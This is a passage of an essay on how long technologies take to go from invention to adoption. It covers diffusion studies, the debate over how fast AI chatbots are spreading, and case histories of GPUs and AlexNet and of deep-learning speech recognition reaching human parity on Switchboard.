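| 4G mobile network | Commercial service starts in Norway, 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues measure solar power's lag from its beginnings in the laboratory but 4G's from 2009, when customers could already buy it, so the 4G figure leaves out all the earlier years of research and standard-setting. For mobile networks, they also counted everyone living within reach of a signal, including people who didn't own a phone. Because the data end in 2023, no country could have a 4G lag of more than 14 years.

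Even allowing for these problems, digital technologies do seem to reach new countries sooner than older inventions did. Fink and colleagues date both the personal computer and the mobile phone to 1973, early enough for long lags to have appeared. Yet both have an average lag of 14 years, and nine out of ten of the countries they kept had adopted the personal computer within 17 years and the mobile phone within 19. The telephone, from 1876, took 51 years on average.

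Even after adopting the technologies, poorer countries used them about half as intensively as rich ones. The list also has a selection problem, because Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted.

Some recent technologies are still slow. A genetically modified crop takes an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). Nuclear power needed 20 years to reach 1% of the market in France, and solar panels needed more than 50 years to reach a meaningful share. WIPO attributes such differences to equipment costs, the need for new infrastructure and the rules each technology must satisfy. For example, genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa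 had a simpler approval process.

### From research to product

Another group of studies examines how long science takes to reach industry. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, studied 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries to find out how many of their new products and processes depended on recent academic research, meaning research from the 15 years before the product went on sale.

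Edwin Mansfield, an economist estimating the financial return on academic research, left out older work because its effects are hard to measure and benefits that arrive decades later add little to the calculated return. This made his estimate more cautious, but it also means that no lag in his data can exceed 15 years. If three products have lags of 5, 9 and 25 years, their average is 13, but Mansfield's rule would exclude the third and lower the average to 7. The rule would also exclude four of the six algorithms in Wissner-Gross's table.

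Mansfield (1998) repeated the study with 77 firms, covering products from 1986 to 1994. According to AcaWiki, a website that summarises academic papers, the lag had shortened significantly since the first study. More than 10% of the new products and processes could not have been developed without a long delay if the academic research had not existed. Both studies used the same 15-year limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain the shorter lag.

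Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) measured how soon American scientists cite each other's papers, and found that the most common lag between a university's paper and a firm's citation of it averaged about three years. WIPO finds that scientific papers are first cited in a patent after ten years on average.

These figures count different kinds of citation and use different statistics. Five papers with lags of 3, 3, 3, 8 and 33 years would have a most frequent lag of 3 years and an average of 10. The most frequent lag is useful to a company that wants to know when its competitors will start reading a new result. But it ignores the longest lags, which matter to someone who wants to know how long an old result may still produce surprises. Neither the most frequent lag nor the average gives the date of a product, since many patents never lead to one.

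The US National Research Council has published a chart that traces large computing industries back to the university and company research behind them. It shows how long research can go on before an industry exists but, like Wissner-Gross's table, covers only successes.

### Is AI spreading faster?

By the economists' definition, ChatGPT's adoption lag was only days. WIPO reports that it had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Fink and colleagues report that more than 70% of the traffic came from the United States at launch, and only about 25% a month later. People already had phones, computers and internet connections, so ChatGPT could spread without new infrastructure. As with 4G, though, this lag is measured from the launch of a finished product, and it is more than five years if measured from the first paper on transformers.

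Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems rely on simple, decades-old statistical formulas and a few hand-picked facts, and none uses a transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in such areas AI use lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

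Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the danger with a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting that a doctor had already noticed the problem. Such mistakes are hard to spot in complex models, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators and careful users to keep adoption slow wherever errors are costly.

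The list of 50 is not conclusive evidence of delay, because an old, simple formula may predict almost as well as a complex model when there are only a few inputs. The sepsis tool's failures show why hospitals should be slow to adopt such tools, but hospitals adopted this one before those failures were known.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to how little people use AI for ordinary work. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Generative AI seems to have spread faster than personal computers, which had reached 20% of adults three years after their first mass-market release, but a computer was expensive and its owner may have used it for many more hours.

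Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. Much of the delay had come from a menu that most people never touched, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one update. Delays that require new laws or staff training won't end as easily, but this case shows that low use doesn't always predict slow growth.

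Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. People often cite this early growth as evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor object that Instagram is of little use until one's friends join, and that Netflix charged a subscription and had little to watch at first. The game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads later proved somewhat disappointing. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work.

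They add that ChatGPT apparently needed another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. But Fink and colleagues give a figure of roughly 500 million users a month by mid-2023. The two can hardly be counting users the same way, so it is risky to draw a growth curve through figures from different sources.

More recent survey figures weaken the objection that people try chatbots and then rarely use them. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults. *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent*, a newsletter report on the survey, puts the share who use chatbots at nearly half, despite its headline, and the share who use them daily at one in four. So about half of users used chatbots daily a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. The survey doesn't show how many hours they spent or how much of that time was for work.

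The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, makes a different objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay for it, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT can just open it. Chatbots can therefore enter a cautious profession without its institutions deciding to adopt them.

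The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which legal professionals' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In the American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 76% and 12% figures are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. They probably differ in which doctors answered and what counted as a clinical decision, and neither measures how often a doctor's choice of treatment changed. Some doctors are clearly bold users of AI, but it is much less clear how much of medicine they account for.

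The AI Futures Project also doubts that hours of use are the right measure. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed how they shop, and an official could decide an important policy in a single session with a chatbot. This is a good point about influence, but hours are more informative about productivity across a whole economy, which depends on how much work gets done differently.

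Much of the disagreement is about whose adoption matters. The AI Futures Project is mostly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its own new model at once because it has skilled staff and few rules in the way, and the group expects this to speed up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor are describing hospitals, courts and ordinary firms. Hospitals could take decades to adopt AI even if AI companies adopt it within days.

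Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their case for slow economic change doesn't extend to crimes such as hacking. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. For these crimes they rely on a separate argument, about whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more and whether society can strengthen its defences in time.

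## Case history: graphics chips and deep learning

In October 2012, three researchers from the University of Toronto presented AlexNet, a neural network that identified objects in photographs much more accurately than any earlier program. They had trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Nvidia had released its first graphics processing unit (GPU) 13 years earlier, in 1999. Its tools for using GPUs for work other than graphics had been available for about 5 years, and ImageNet, the collection of photographs that AlexNet learned from, had been available for 3. AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

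### Why the chips suit neural networks

To draw one frame of a video game, a computer has to work out the colour of every pixel on the screen. The calculation is much the same for each pixel, and for most pixels it doesn't depend on another pixel's result. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a computer, is good at working through a list of instructions in order. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many simpler processors that follow the same instructions on different pixels at the same time.

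Neural networks need the same kind of work. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. A layer of 1,000 units that each receive 1,000 numbers needs a million multiplications for one photograph, and 100 million for a batch of 100 photographs. None of these multiplications depends on the result of another, so a chip with more processors can do more of them at once. Training repeats these calculations millions of times.

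### Disguising a network as a picture

Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits Nvidia with inventing the GPU in 1999. Manufacturers later let programmers write short programs, called shaders, to set the colour of each pixel. Anyone who wanted to use the chip for something else had to express the problem as a drawing task.

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, did this for a small network that finds text in images. They stored the network's weights as one picture and its inputs as another. They had the chip draw a rectangle over the whole screen, with a shader that multiplied a row of the first picture by a column of the second to get each pixel's colour. The finished picture was the layer's output. On an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro card, this was about 20 times faster than on a CPU, even though packing the numbers into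 pictures took almost 90% of the GPU's time. But Oh and Jung used the GPU only to run the network, which is much less work than training it.

A year later, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a two-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra was up to 3.3 times faster than their basic CPU program. Intel's mathematical software made the same CPU 2.2 times faster, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times faster than a well-programmed CPU. A rival card, ATI's Radeon X800, was up to 7 times faster but rounded numbers too coarsely for training, which adds up many tiny adjustments, and the network trained on it made about twice as many errors. The team needed about twenty shaders, and neither manufacturer had published the details of its chip's memory that would have helped make them faster.

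Nvidia removed much of this difficulty with CUDA, which it announced in late 2006 and released in 2007. CUDA let people program a GPU in a language similar to C, without having to work with triangles or pixels. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was thinking of uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration, but investors doubted that the market was big enough. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, a year when most shares fell. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

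A few neural network researchers quickly began using graphics chips. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained networks on unlabelled patches of photographs with an Nvidia GTX 280. Training was up to 70 times faster than on a CPU, and the time needed for a network with 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to about a day. The recent networks of this type that they list had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters. They measured speed but did not show that the bigger networks recognised anything better.

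In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) deliberately chose an old, plain kind of network and trained it on a GTX 280 graphics card, which ran the main training steps 40 times faster than on a CPU. Their best network misread 35 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, against 39 for the previous record, which had needed a more complicated method. It trained for 114.5 hours, which would have been about six months at a fortieth of the speed. Four digits is a small margin, but the result suggested that faster hardware could replace cleverer algorithms.

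The same Swiss laboratory then moved to convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns, such as an edge or a corner, all over an image. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported an error rate of 19.51% on CIFAR-10's small photographs, the lowest published at the time. Later in 2011, a group of their networks won a traffic-sign recognition contest. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the laboratory's co-director, wrote in the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that the networks got 0.56% of the signs wrong, while people got 1.19% wrong and the best method that wasn't a neural network made about six times as many errors as the networks.

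### Building ImageNet

Computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began planning the ImageNet dataset in 2006 and took up a post at Princeton in January 2007. Li had earlier built a dataset of 9,000 images and found that programs did better with more varied examples. ImageNet was meant to cover every kind of object, using categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning. A mentor told Li that the idea went much too far.

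Finding pictures was easy, but only about one in ten search results showed the right thing, so people had to check them. In *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng (2017) give their initial estimate of how long this would take. With 40,000 categories and 10,000 candidate pictures for each, checking every picture three times at two pictures a second would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break. They considered letting a program do some of the choosing, but then the dataset could be only as good as the best programs of the day.

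The solution was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website launched a couple of years earlier where people do small tasks for pay. Some 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled pictures between 2007 and 2010. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team handled disagreements between workers. At least ten people voted on a sample of pictures from each category, and the results determined how many votes the other pictures in that category needed. Pictures for "Burmese cat" needed more votes than those for "cat". In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the pictures were labelled correctly.

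The last input ImageNet itself needed was therefore a cheap way to hire thousands of people for a few minutes each. ImageNet was released in 2009 with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and it later grew to about 15 million in 22,000. AlexNet learned mainly from a subset of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, which Li's team prepared for an annual contest that began in 2010. The lag between ImageNet and AlexNet is 3 years if counted from the release, or 2 if counted from the first contest.

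### AlexNet

In the contest, a program could make five guesses about each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The first two winners did not use neural networks, and the second was only slightly better than the first.

| Year | Winning error rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Older methods |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Older methods |
| 2012 | 15.3% | AlexNet |
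| 2014 | 6.7% | GoogLeNet |
| 2015 | 3.57% | ResNet |
| 2017 | 2.25% | SENet |

Work on AlexNet began in 2011. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, Ilya Sutskever, a student of Geoffrey Hinton's, persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written a CUDA program that trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. He extended it to run on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. In the arrival formula, that year is d, the time needed to combine the inputs.

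*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that AlexNet had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. AlexNet's error rate in the ImageNet contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest's images got 18.2%, still 8 points better than the runner-up.

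New methods also helped. A simpler formula for each unit's output made a small test network learn six times faster. The team also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that the network can't rely on just a few of them. Without dropout, the network overfitted, learning the training photographs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Hinton's group had published dropout only that July. If AlexNet couldn't have won without it, the lag after the last input arrived was about three months. But Krizhevsky and Sutskever had helped develop dropout, so its arrival was hardly independent of the project.

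The contest results partly fit the prediction that a capability held back by a missing input should arrive with a jump. The winning error rate fell by 9% in 2011 and by 41% in 2012. But it then fell by about a third a year until 2014 and by almost half in 2015. So 2012 looks more like the start of a period of much faster progress than a single jump.

### Which starting date an observer could have picked

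Someone trying to predict AlexNet could have started counting from several events, most of which looked unimportant at the time.

| Event | Year | Years before AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's first GPU | 1999 | 13 |
| Steinkraus and colleagues train a network on a GPU | 2005 | 7 |
| Nvidia releases CUDA | 2007 | 5 |
| Raina and colleagues report a 70-fold speed-up; Li's team releases ImageNet | 2009 | 3 |
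| GPU-trained networks win four image contests | 2011 | 1 |

The 13-year lag is counted from the first GPU, released in 1999, which could not have trained AlexNet. Nobody had much reason to start training neural networks on graphics chips that year either. Even the GTX 280 that Raina and colleagues used later had only 1 gigabyte of memory, while the two cards that trained AlexNet had 6 gigabytes in total. Krizhevsky's team still wrote that memory was one of the two main limits on the network's size.

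In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues pointed out that GPUs were improving faster than CPUs, and that the latest generation had doubled their speed-up. A careful reader could have extended that trend, which suggested that training large networks would soon be cheap, but not what to train them on, since Li had yet to start on ImageNet.

The best starting date is probably 2009, when the chips, the programming tools and the first version of the dataset were all public. Hinton, who had just used CUDA for speech recognition, told an audience of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards. Someone who took his advice seriously would have had three years' warning of AlexNet. But they would also have seen the ImageNet paper given a poster instead of a talk, and then CUDA's downloads fall and the ImageNet contest stall for two years. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

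The evidence from 2011 was clearer but easy to dismiss. Networks trained on GPUs were already better than people at reading traffic signs, a year before AlexNet and without ImageNet. Hsu writes that the four contest wins did not change the field of computer vision because the datasets were small. A specialist could reasonably have doubted that a method that worked on road signs would work on 1,000 kinds of object.

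### Why it didn't happen sooner

The algorithms had existed for decades before AlexNet. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, dates the first convolutional network to his own work in 1988, which would make AlexNet's lag 24 years. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, dates it to 1979, which would make the lag 33 years. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had about a thousand times as many parameters as one he described in 1998.

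In the 1990s the hardware was far too slow for a network of that size. According to LeCun, a typical research workstation of the time performed 10 million operations a second, while the graphics cards behind the revival performed about a trillion. A day's work for one of those cards would have taken the workstation about 270 years. LeCun's colleagues at Bell Laboratories built special chips, one of which ran a small convolutional network about 500 times faster than the best workstations. They came close to using two of these chips in products for reading envelopes and cheques, but eventually chose software on more ordinary processors.

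Programming tools explain part of the later delay. The GPU speed-up for training rose from about 3 times in 2005 to between 40 and 70 times soon after CUDA's release, though faster chips account for some of that. Large clusters of ordinary processors could also provide enough computing power. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections at Google in three days, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. Google could probably have trained something like AlexNet without GPUs, but CUDA and cheap graphics cards made such experiments possible for a student.

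Cheque reading provides some of the evidence that a lack of data held neural networks back. LeCun recalls that in the 1990s large labelled datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as reading handwriting. By the end of that decade, his team's convolutional network was reading between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States, so neural networks were in everyday use for a task with enough data more than ten years before AlexNet. But a cheque is a much simpler image than a photograph, so reading it also took less computing power. AlexNet gives more direct evidence. Krizhevsky and colleagues had 1.2 million photographs but still had to crop and mirror them to create more examples, and they wrote that without these extra examples they would have had to use much smaller networks.

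The contests of 2010 and 2011 show that data alone was not enough. Nobody entered a deep network in either year, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. This is the best evidence that too few people believed in neural networks. Li recalls that most of the field saw them as a museum piece. LeCun says that computer vision researchers largely ignored convolutional networks' record results in tasks such as spotting pedestrians.

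If more researchers had believed in neural networks, one of them might have started on the contest in 2010 and won it in 2011, although without dropout. Disbelief therefore explains a year or two of the delay after the dataset arrived. It may also have delayed the dataset and the tools, but it cannot account for most of the 13 years, because even a convinced researcher in 2003 would have had neither CUDA nor a million labelled photographs. Disbelief was also partly a result of the other shortages. Neural networks couldn't consistently beat their rivals on the computers and datasets of the time, so it was reasonable to work on something else.

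Going by my dates, the main obstacles were roughly slow chips and poor tools until about 2007, missing data until 2009 or 2010, and then a shortage of people willing to try. The boundaries are uncertain, and the people who tell this history often took part in it. MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019) reports that Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said hardware had enabled the deep learning revolution. Fei-Fei Li and Deng quoted Wissner-Gross's suggestion that datasets might be the key limit. Experiments such as Andrej Karpathy's rerun of a 1989 network with modern methods can separate the causes better.

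### After 2012

Researchers switched to deep networks quickly, and by 2014 nearly all the contest's entries used them. LeCun gives much of the credit to the Toronto team's decision to publish its code. Researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and elsewhere had already run convolutional networks on GPUs, but the published code let anyone reproduce the winning result and the many small tricks it depended on.

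Even so, each research group had to write and tune its own GPU code for the basic operations, and often rewrite it when new chips came out. In 2014, 7 years after CUDA and 2 years after AlexNet, Nvidia released cuDNN, a free library of these operations. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) report in *cuDNN* that the library made Caffe, a popular program for training convolutional networks, 36% faster. That was a modest gain for people who already had good code, and the library mattered more to those who had none.

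Within months, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed a company and Google had bought it for $44 million. The purchase shows how soon one firm saw the value of the work, but not how soon the work was deployed. By early 2019, according to LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, its users were uploading 2 to 3 billion photographs a day, and several convolutional networks examined each one within two seconds to suggest tags, detect nudity and violence, and write captions for blind users. Image recognition therefore reached this scale at most about six years after AlexNet. Deep networks for speech recognition had reached Android phones faster, within 18 months of the first big improvements in 2009.

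Nvidia's market value then rose from less than $10 billion in 2012 to more than $3 trillion in 2024, mostly because of demand for AI GPUs. Demand from AI also made the chips better suited to neural networks. In 2005 the Radeon card failed at training because it stored each number in only 24 bits. By 2019, LeCun wrote, developers could do routine training with 16 bits, which both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs supported.

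## Case history: speech recognition

Speech recognition lagged much further behind its data than image recognition, where ImageNet was 3 years old when AlexNet was trained on it. Deep neural networks had their first big success at recognizing ordinary conversation in 2011, after training on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls that had been on sale for about 18 years.

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. Its usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. Suppose someone says "please call me back after lunch" and the recogniser writes "please call back after the launch". It has dropped "me", added "the" and got "lunch" wrong, which is three errors in six words, or 50%. All errors count equally, although "launch" would confuse a reader more than a stray "the".

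### Hidden Markov models

In 1972, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-I, which recognised spoken chess moves. They chose chess because its language is well defined. Two years later James and Janet Baker developed DRAGON, which relied on statistics, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. Their method, the hidden Markov model, was still the basis of most speech recognisers in 2012.

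The program first cuts the recording into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers that describe its sound. It treats a word as a chain of speech sounds and usually splits each sound into three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. A speaker passes through these states in order, spending a few frames in each. The states are "hidden" because the program must infer them from the sound.

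An acoustic model scores how well each frame fits each state, and a language model scores how likely each word is to follow the words before it. The program then searches for the word sequence with the highest combined score. Suppose a caller on a bad line says "I need a new coat". The acoustic model might give "goat" 0.6 and "coat" 0.5. But if the language model gives "coat" 0.02 after "a new" and "goat" 0.001, multiplying the scores gives 0.01 for "coat" and 0.0006 for "goat", so the program writes "coat".

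An algorithm estimates these scores from transcribed recordings, so the method created a demand for large collections of transcribed speech. Until about 2011 the acoustic model was usually a Gaussian mixture model, which uses a blend of bell-shaped curves to describe the frames that belong to each state.

### The recordings

Commercial products were still very limited in 1990. *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), from Bell Laboratories, describes hardware that could recognise digits from any caller, or several thousand separate words from one person whose voice it had learned.

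By then researchers had their first widely shared collection, TIMIT, which holds only about five hours of speech, from 630 Americans who each read ten sentences aloud. The paper describing it dates from 1986, and the CD-ROM came out in October 1990, according to *DARPA TIMIT* (1993) by NIST, the US standards agency, which also ran the main speech recognition tests. In late 1991, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had people record themselves reading *Wall Street Journal* articles. These recordings are behind the 1994 entry in Wissner-Gross's table. Paul and Baker's *The Design for the Wall Street Journal-based CSR Corpus* describes them as DARPA's first general-purpose English collection with a large vocabulary.

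People speak less clearly in conversation than when they read aloud. Texas Instruments collected the Switchboard calls in 1990–91 using a computer that phoned volunteers, connected each one to a stranger and gave them a topic. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) describes a collection of about 2,400 calls among 543 speakers, totalling about 260 hours and first released in 1992–93. The distributor charged $10,000 for it until January 2000, when it cut the price to $2,000, according to *SWITCHBOARD-1 Price Reduction* (Linguistic Data Consortium, 2000). For a small research group that could afford Switchboard only after the price cut, the lag to the 2011 result may therefore be closer to 11 years than 18. In the early 2000s, the Fisher collection added about 1,700 hours of similar calls.

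In the meantime, researchers used Switchboard to improve hidden Markov models, and the error rate fell by more than half between 1995 and 2000. Most of the early figures below come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The figures are not all based on the same test calls, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Year | System | Word error rate |
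|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Hidden Markov model | 43% |
| 2000 | Hidden Markov model, Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | Hidden Markov model, IBM | 15.2% |
| 2011 | First deep neural network, Microsoft | 16.1% |
| 2015 | Several deep networks combined, IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Several deep networks combined, Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 (March) | Several deep networks combined, IBM | 5.5% |
| 2017 (August) | Several deep networks combined, Microsoft | 5.1% |

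### What the neural networks replaced

Researchers had already tried neural networks as acoustic models around 1990, with a single layer of units between input and output. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, reports that these networks did not improve on Gaussian mixtures enough to replace them. Neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time were good enough to train networks with many layers on a lot of data.

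Deep networks first succeeded in 2009 on TIMIT, a benchmark that is scored by counting wrong speech sounds instead of wrong words. In Hinton and colleagues' comparison, a six-layer network got 22.4% of the sounds wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best of the older methods. But at about the same time, another group made a similar gain by refining the old approach, and a well-tuned Gaussian mixture system in the same comparison reached 21.7%. Progress on TIMIT also didn't always carry over to harder tasks, so an outsider in 2009 had little reason to expect a revolution.

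The result on Switchboard was much stronger. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network and kept the rest of the hidden Markov system. This cut the error rate on one set of test calls by a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. To match that, the old method needed almost seven times as much recorded speech and several passes over each call.

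This jump does not appear in the table of records. At 16.1%, the new network was no better than IBM's 2004 system, the product of years of tuning. But laboratories could now reach that level more easily. Saon and colleagues wrote that by 2015 many groups could reach 12–14% with much simpler systems. Anyone who watched only the best published score would have noticed the change a few years late.

Which input had been missing is less obvious. On Switchboard, depth lowered the error rate far more than pretraining, the new algorithm that had seemed to be the answer in 2009. Pretraining teaches a network's layers one at a time to model the structure of speech before the network sees any labels, and it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 22.4%, barely better than the Gaussian mixtures' 23.6%, while a seven-layer network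 with about the same number of parameters got 17.1%. Both networks looked at several neighbouring frames at once. Without those frames, the one-layer network got 26.0%, which was worse than the Gaussian mixtures.

Hinton and colleagues estimate that a GPU made training deep networks 10 to 100 times faster, so cheap GPUs are the most plausible candidate for the last input to arrive. If the starting point is Nvidia's release of CUDA in 2007, the lag was 2 years to the TIMIT result and 4 to the Switchboard one. But the new systems also depended on the old ones. The labels used to train the network, which showed which state each frame belonged to, came from a hidden Markov model with Gaussian mixtures, and a better model of this kind produced a better network.

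Wissner-Gross's suggestion that AI progress is mostly limited by the availability of datasets therefore doesn't fit this case well. Seide's team trained its acoustic model on recordings from the early 1990s, which someone with enough computing power could have used much sooner.

### Why it reached phones so quickly

*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, co-written by Raj Reddy, who led the early work at Carnegie Mellon, asks why it took so long to get to services such as Apple's Siri. Siri came well over 30 years after DRAGON, while deep networks were in use on phones only a few years after the first good ones.

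Google and Microsoft were already running voice services for phones, using hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures. The companies' servers did the recognition, so a company could switch to a better acoustic model without users having to do anything. Users had also supplied training data. Microsoft's researchers trained a deep network on 24 hours of recordings from its Bing voice search app, which were full of background noise, music and sloppy pronunciation. The share of sentences with an error fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. On recordings from Google's live voice input service, a deep network cut the word error rate from 16.0% to 12.3%, although the older model was trained on much more speech.

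Speed could have been an obstacle. At first a deep network needed 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, so it would have fallen steadily further behind the speaker. Storing its weights less precisely and using fast instructions already built into ordinary processors cut this to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy. A GPU could do it in 0.066 seconds.

The exact date of the switch is uncertain. LeCun's figure of 18 months from the first big improvements in 2009 would put deep networks on Android phones by mid-2011. But the joint paper, published in November 2012, still describes Google's full system for voice input as a Gaussian mixture model. LeCun may have been counting from the later results on larger vocabularies. Either way, the switch was quick, as the theory predicts for a tool that fits into existing work.

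### The argument over human parity

In May 2015, Saon's team at IBM predicted that machines could match human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade, probably with several orders of magnitude more training data. Seventeen months later, Microsoft announced that it had matched human accuracy using roughly the same 2,000 hours of calls as IBM.

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) used neural networks for much of the language model as well, which cut the error rate of one of their best acoustic models from 8.6% to 6.6%. They then combined many different networks to reach 5.8%. Training on many GPUs at once cut the time for each acoustic model from months to between one and three weeks, so they could try more designs.

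Microsoft's researchers also had to measure how well people do. Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4%, but its only source was a "personal communication". Microsoft regularly sent recordings to a transcription company, so the team included the test calls in one week's batch without comment. One person transcribed each segment and a second corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9%, against the machine's 5.8%. The difference, about 21 words in a test of about 21,400, was not statistically significant. On CallHome, a harder set of conversations between friends and relatives, the error rates were 11.3% for people and 11.0% for the machine.

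IBM doubted that Microsoft's human baseline was the best people could do. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) hired three experienced transcribers and a fourth to check their work. The three knew the scoring conventions and listened to each recording several times. The best of them had a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system had 5.5% and 10.3%, a new record, but worse than the best transcriber on both. IBM could fairly have used any of the three as its human baseline, since even the worst beat Microsoft's after checking.

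Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 people in the Switchboard test calls appear in the training recordings, so a network might have memorised how they talk. Stolcke and Droppo replied for Microsoft in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017). The machine did worse on the four new speakers, with an error rate of 7.5% against 5.9% for the rest. But the human transcribers, who had never heard any of the 40, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%. This suggests that those four were harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to settle the point.

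Stolcke and Droppo also argued that there is no natural ceiling on human accuracy, because one can always hire more transcribers or let them confer. Microsoft had measured ordinary professional work, while IBM had measured something closer to the best that careful people can do. Using IBM's stricter standard delays parity on Switchboard by only ten months, to August 2017, when Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported a 5.1% error rate in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, matching IBM's best transcriber. The choice of standard matters much more for CallHome, where IBM's transcriber made about a third fewer errors than the best machine.

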